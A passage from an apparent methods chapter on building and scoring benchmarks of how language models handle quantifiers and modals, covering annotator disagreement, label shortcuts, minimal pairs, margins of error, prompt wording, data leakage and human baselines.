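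GPT-4 chose the majority's reading 98% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues showed it only the two statements, without the ambiguous sentence, it still chose the majority's answer 75% of the time, so part of its score came from one statement being more plausible than the other. The 75% agreement filter also removed the sentences on which readers were split. A high score on the rest shows that a model picks the reading people clearly prefer, but not that it can detect the other one.

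A designer who wants to test only entailment can avoid the ambiguity by rewriting the sentence. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes writing an unambiguous version for each reading and labelling each version separately. For example, "Every attendee went to an event, and it was the same event for all of them" has only one reading. The designer can also choose a conclusion that follows on both readings, such as "every attendee went to at least one event". Neither method measures how a model handles the ambiguity.

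### When annotators keep disagreeing

A vote gives every item a label, even if a second group of annotators would vote differently. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) examined whether such disagreement is only noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five NLI collections, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair's hypothesis on a sliding scale from definitely not true to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

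If every pair had one true answer that people missed by varying amounts, the ratings for a pair would form a single bell curve. The researchers set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but for about 20% of them the flexible model had a second curve, representing another group of raters, with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the two models differed, the flexible one usually predicted the set-aside ratings better, so new annotators would probably split the same way.

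One of the split pairs concerned event factuality, and people disagreed about whether an event must have happened if someone confessed to it. A vote still gives such a pair a definite label, so a model whose answer matches the large minority's counts as wrong.

Giving raters more context did not settle these disagreements. In a separate experiment, raters saw two words, two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence, and their ratings varied most when they saw the full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as preliminary, because longer texts also require more attention.

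The collections' original labels matched the new majority for 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MultiNLI pairs. Some of the mismatch may come from dividing the sliding scale into three equal parts to recover the three labels. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020) keeps the usual three labels, so old and new votes can be compared directly.

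Annotators sometimes disagree even when only one answer is defensible. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports a failed attempt to collect labels for sentences such as "she began the book", which don't say what she began to do. Typically only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because some of them had trouble imagining a different scenario. The researchers think the annotators would have agreed after discussion.

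Annotators can split the same way on two items for different reasons. If a third of them say that "Ann could have left" entails "Ann left", they have probably failed to imagine a case where she stayed. If a third say that "some of the blocks are red" entails "not all of them are", they are probably reporting what a speaker would mean. Because the votes don't show the reasons, a designer has to ask annotators for them or fix the standard in advance.

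### Written, edited and generated items

How the items are produced limits what the score can show. Linguists wrote the short problems in FraCaS by hand. For *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine language tasks, researchers built an extra diagnostic set by editing sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) used programs to generate eight sets, each about one kind of inference. In *GQG*, Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) generated a set about quantifiers for the GenBench workshop.

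| Test | How the items arose | Size | Source of labels | Phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS | written by hand | 346 problems, 80 of them on quantifiers | experts | quantifiers, plurals, pronouns, ellipsis, adjectives, comparatives, time, verbs, attitudes |
| GLUE diagnostic set | edited natural sentences | about 1,100 items | the researchers | word meaning, sentence structure, logic (including quantifiers and monotonicity), world knowledge |
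| Semantic fragments | templates and a small grammar | 40,000 pairs, including training data | formal rules | negation, "and", quantifiers, counting, "if", comparatives, monotonicity (two sets) |
| GQG | one template | 18,360 questions | program code | 15 quantifiers |

None of the four tests has a category for modals. The closest categories are the GLUE items on whether a verb implies that something happened and the 13 FraCaS problems on attitudes such as knowing and believing.

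Experts can choose revealing problems, but they can't write many. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) considers FraCaS, an expert-written test, too small to support general conclusions. The answers in FraCaS are also unevenly distributed, with 52% "yes", 27% "don't know" and 9% "no". The other 12% are replies such as "Not many". For example, one problem states that few great tenors are poor and asks whether there are great tenors who are poor, and the answer is "Not many".

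The GLUE researchers made each pair by changing as few words as possible in a sentence, then labelled the pair in both directions. "Our deepest sympathies are with all those affected by this accident" entails the same statement about one victim, but not the reverse. To check whether the wording gave away the labels, they trained two classifiers to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. These got 32.7% and 36.4% of the diagnostic items right, close to guessing.

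The GLUE labels aren't equally common, so the researchers replaced accuracy with a correlation between the predicted and correct labels, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best of their 2018 models scored 85 on items with "all" and similar words, but no model scored above 12 on downward monotone items. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that "all" is easier. *GLUE* advises against comparing categories because the researchers picked the examples by hand and may have picked harder ones for one category than for another.

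Templates make it possible to build large test sets with exact labels. Richardson and colleagues found that BERT, after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, scored only 47.3% on their six logic sets. After a few more minutes of training on examples from these sets, it scored 98.0% and lost only 1.3 points on MultiNLI. The names of people and places in the test items did not occur in the new training data, so BERT had not memorised the items. But it may have learned the templates, which would not help with other sentences. Some of its errors before the extra training may also have come from the unfamiliar style of the sentences rather than their logic.

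The templates also contained clues to the labels. A simple network trained on the hypotheses alone got 49.3% of the logic items right, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. A rule can also produce a label that a reader has good reason to reject. For example, one premise says that everyone has visited every place, and the hypothesis is that Virgil didn't visit Barry. The label is "neutral", which is right if Barry is a person. But Barry is also a town in Wales, and if the hypothesis refers to the town, the label should be "contradiction".

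In GQG, each question describes 50 objects, each large or small, and asks something like "Are all of the tables large?" The number of large objects runs from 0 to 50. Combining 12 kinds of object, 15 quantifiers, 51 counts and 2 adjectives gives 18,360 questions. The correct answer is "false" for 53.2% of them, so the answers are nearly balanced overall.

But the answers are not balanced within each quantifier. "All of the tables are large" is true for only one of the 51 numbers, so a model that always answers "false" gets 98% of the "all" questions right. "At least 3" is true for 48 of the 51. A model that gave each quantifier its more common answer, regardless of the number, would score 80% on the whole test. The five Pythia models that Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld tested, small models from 2023, did not use this shortcut and scored between 46% and 52%. The largest one's accuracy and F1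 score together imply that it answered "true" about 96% of the time.

### A small test of "some", "all" and "could"

A designer can avoid most of these faults in a test of the two inferences that matter most here. A model could pass the obvious four-item version by looking only at the conclusion. The items go from "some" to "all", from "all" to "some", from "could have left" to "left", and from "left" to "could have left". The correct answers are "no", "yes", "no" and "yes", so the model could get all four right by saying "no" when the conclusion has "all" or a plain "left", and "yes" otherwise.

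In the version below, every conclusion appears with both answers. The words "dax" and "wug" and the name "Zorn" are invented, so the model has no stored facts about them.

| Conclusion | Premise that makes the answer "yes" | Premise that makes the answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Every dax is red. | All of the daxes are red. | Some of the daxes are red. |
| Some of the daxes are red. | All of the daxes are red. | All of the wugs are red. |
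| Zorn left. | Zorn managed to leave. | Zorn could have left. |
| Zorn could have left. | Zorn left. | Everyone knows that Zorn did not leave. |

Each row is a minimal pair. The instructions would say that there are several daxes and several wugs on a table, so that an "all" sentence can't be true merely because there are none. They would also say that "Zorn could have left" means that nothing anyone knows rules out that Zorn left. Without this definition, a reader could take "could have" to mean a missed opportunity and reasonably answer "no" in the last row. The question would be "If the first sentence is true, must the second be true?"

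A model could still find the right answer by spotting "some of the daxes" or "could have", because these phrases appear in the premise only when the answer is "no". The designer can block this shortcut by adding pairs that share a premise but have different answers. For example, "Some of the daxes are red" guarantees that at least one dax is red, but not that every dax is. "Zorn could have left" guarantees that it isn't certain that Zorn stayed, but not that Zorn left.

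### Scoring by item and by pair

Suppose the designer uses other invented words, colours and actions to make 100 such pairs, or 200 items, and puts each item in a separate conversation. The score can be the share of items the model gets right, or the share of pairs in which it gets both right. The table shows the expected scores of four imaginary models.

| Model | Items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
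| Always says "no" | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Is right 80% of the time, independently on each item | 80% | 64% |
| Is right on every "no" item and on 60% of "yes" items | 80% | 60% |

A model that always says "no" gets exactly one item right in every pair, so it never gets both right. A model that has an independent 80% chance of being right on each item has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of getting both right.

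Like the competence floor, scoring by pair reveals when a model always gives the same answer, but it doesn't replace scoring by item. A model that gets 160 of 200 items right gets both items right in 60 of the 100 pairs if its 40 errors all fall in different pairs, and in 80 if the errors come two to a pair. Models with quite different item scores could likewise have the same pair score of 64%. Reporting both scores, along with separate accuracies for "yes" and "no" items, lets a reader tell such models apart.

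The number of items determines how far chance can move a score. For a score p on n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 80% on 50 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 11 percentage points, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. If two models score 80% and 70% on separate sets of 50 items, the difference could easily be due to chance.

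The formula assumes that the items are independent. If a model treats all versions of "some of the daxes are red" alike, 25 of them provide little more information than one. The formula gives GQG a margin of under one point, but GQG's questions all follow a single template, so the margin doesn't cover how a model would do on other wordings.

### Wording the question and the answer

A model may answer wrongly because of how a question is worded, even if it can make the inference being tested. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models whether people in 138 short stories were covered by their insurance, given how ordinary speakers would understand a word in the policy. They worded each question in nine ways, such as "Is John covered by the insurance?", "Is John not covered by the insurance?" and versions that asked whether the model disagreed with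 a statement. All nine wordings led to the same judgment in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of story and model.

Some of the wordings are hard for people too, especially the one that asks whether you disagree that John is not covered. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the judgments were unanimous in only 33% of cases. On the plainest wording, three Llama models gave the same judgment for all 138 stories, so they probably weren't using the stories. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, and the researchers read each judgment from the model's first word, so the results may not hold for reasoning models.

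Models can do worse when asked about a sentence's meaning than when they have to use it. Kamath and colleagues put some of their scope sentences into another study's true-or-false format, which asks whether a sentence may, cannot or can only have a given meaning. GPT-4 got 64% right, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 98% when it only had to pick the likelier of two statements. The true-or-false questions used different sentences and also required the model to recognise less likely readings, so the gap isn't due to wording alone.

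Comparing the probabilities of two answers avoids such questions, but it doesn't reliably raise scores. Cho's small models mostly scored lower that way on implicatures. Free-text answers can include "possibly", but someone has to grade them. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, regraded free-text answers from an earlier comprehension study and judged that 25% had received an ungenerous or incorrect score.

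Instructions should also specify which standard the model should use. Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how acceptable seven odd sentences were, and its ratings changed when they asked for the ratings that professional linguists would give. In a test of "some", the instructions should make clear whether the question is about what must be true or what the speaker meant.

Turning reasoning on helped models follow stated rules about possible worlds, but it also made most open models read "some" more literally. A test should run each model with and without reasoning where possible. It should also report the reasoning setting and the length limit, because if the limit cuts off the reasoning, the score partly reflects the limit.

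### Items that a model may have seen

Published tests and their answers can end up in training data. FraCaS has been public since 1996 and GQNLI since 2022, and Beauchemin and colleagues used French versions of both in 2025. The problems stay the same in translation, so a model that has learned the English answers may still score higher on the French versions.

Items generated by a program are easier to replace, because the designer can draw new names and numbers for every test, preferably with some changes that reverse the correct answer. If a model scores much higher on the published items than on new ones of the same form, leakage is a likely reason. If a model helps write the new items, its own score on them may be inflated. Kamath and colleagues used GPT-4 to help expand their set to 837 sentences, then had people check the results. GPT-4 scored 96% on the larger set, and the researchers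 note that it had generated the data.

### Comparing models with people

A human score used as a target depends on the test conditions as much as a model's score does. In 2024, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported that people, who scored about 90%, understood simple English statements much better than language models did. Goldberg and colleagues repeated the test with 120 people. Half saw the statement and the question together, and half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

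| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People who could reread the statement | 85.2% |
| People who could not reread it | 73.0% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 100% |

The published version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026), concludes that the original study overestimated people and underestimated models. The evidence that it underestimated models is strong. Llama 2 70B, for instance, gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative on every item. There is less support for the claim that it overestimated people. Goldberg and colleagues regard reading without going back as more natural, but a model still has the statement available when it processes the question, so its position is more similar to that of people who could reread. Those people did slightly better than GPT-4. The o1 result doesn't depend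 on whether people could reread.

Some of the gold labels are doubtful as well. In one item, Mary kissed Alice and Cleo, and the question is "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is "no", but the text doesn't specify whether anyone kissed Mary, and a reader may assume that someone kissed her back. Two fifths of the items involved kissing, hugging or greeting, and both people and the weakest models did worse on these.

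The comparison between people and models also depends on how the labels were chosen. On the scope sentences, people scored 90% and GPT-4 scored 98%, but the correct label was the reading most people chose. A person who chose a minority reading was marked wrong even if that reading was possible, while a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score 100%. GPT-4 was therefore better than a typical person at predicting what most people would say, but it didn't necessarily understand the sentences better.

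The human baseline also depends on who takes the test. For the GLUE diagnostic set, six language-technology researchers labelled 50 of the pairs in both directions and scored 80, while the best model scored 28 overall on the same scale. People without such training might have scored lower. In the small test above, they would need the same definition of "could have" as the model, and some practice with it, before their score could serve as a baseline for logic.
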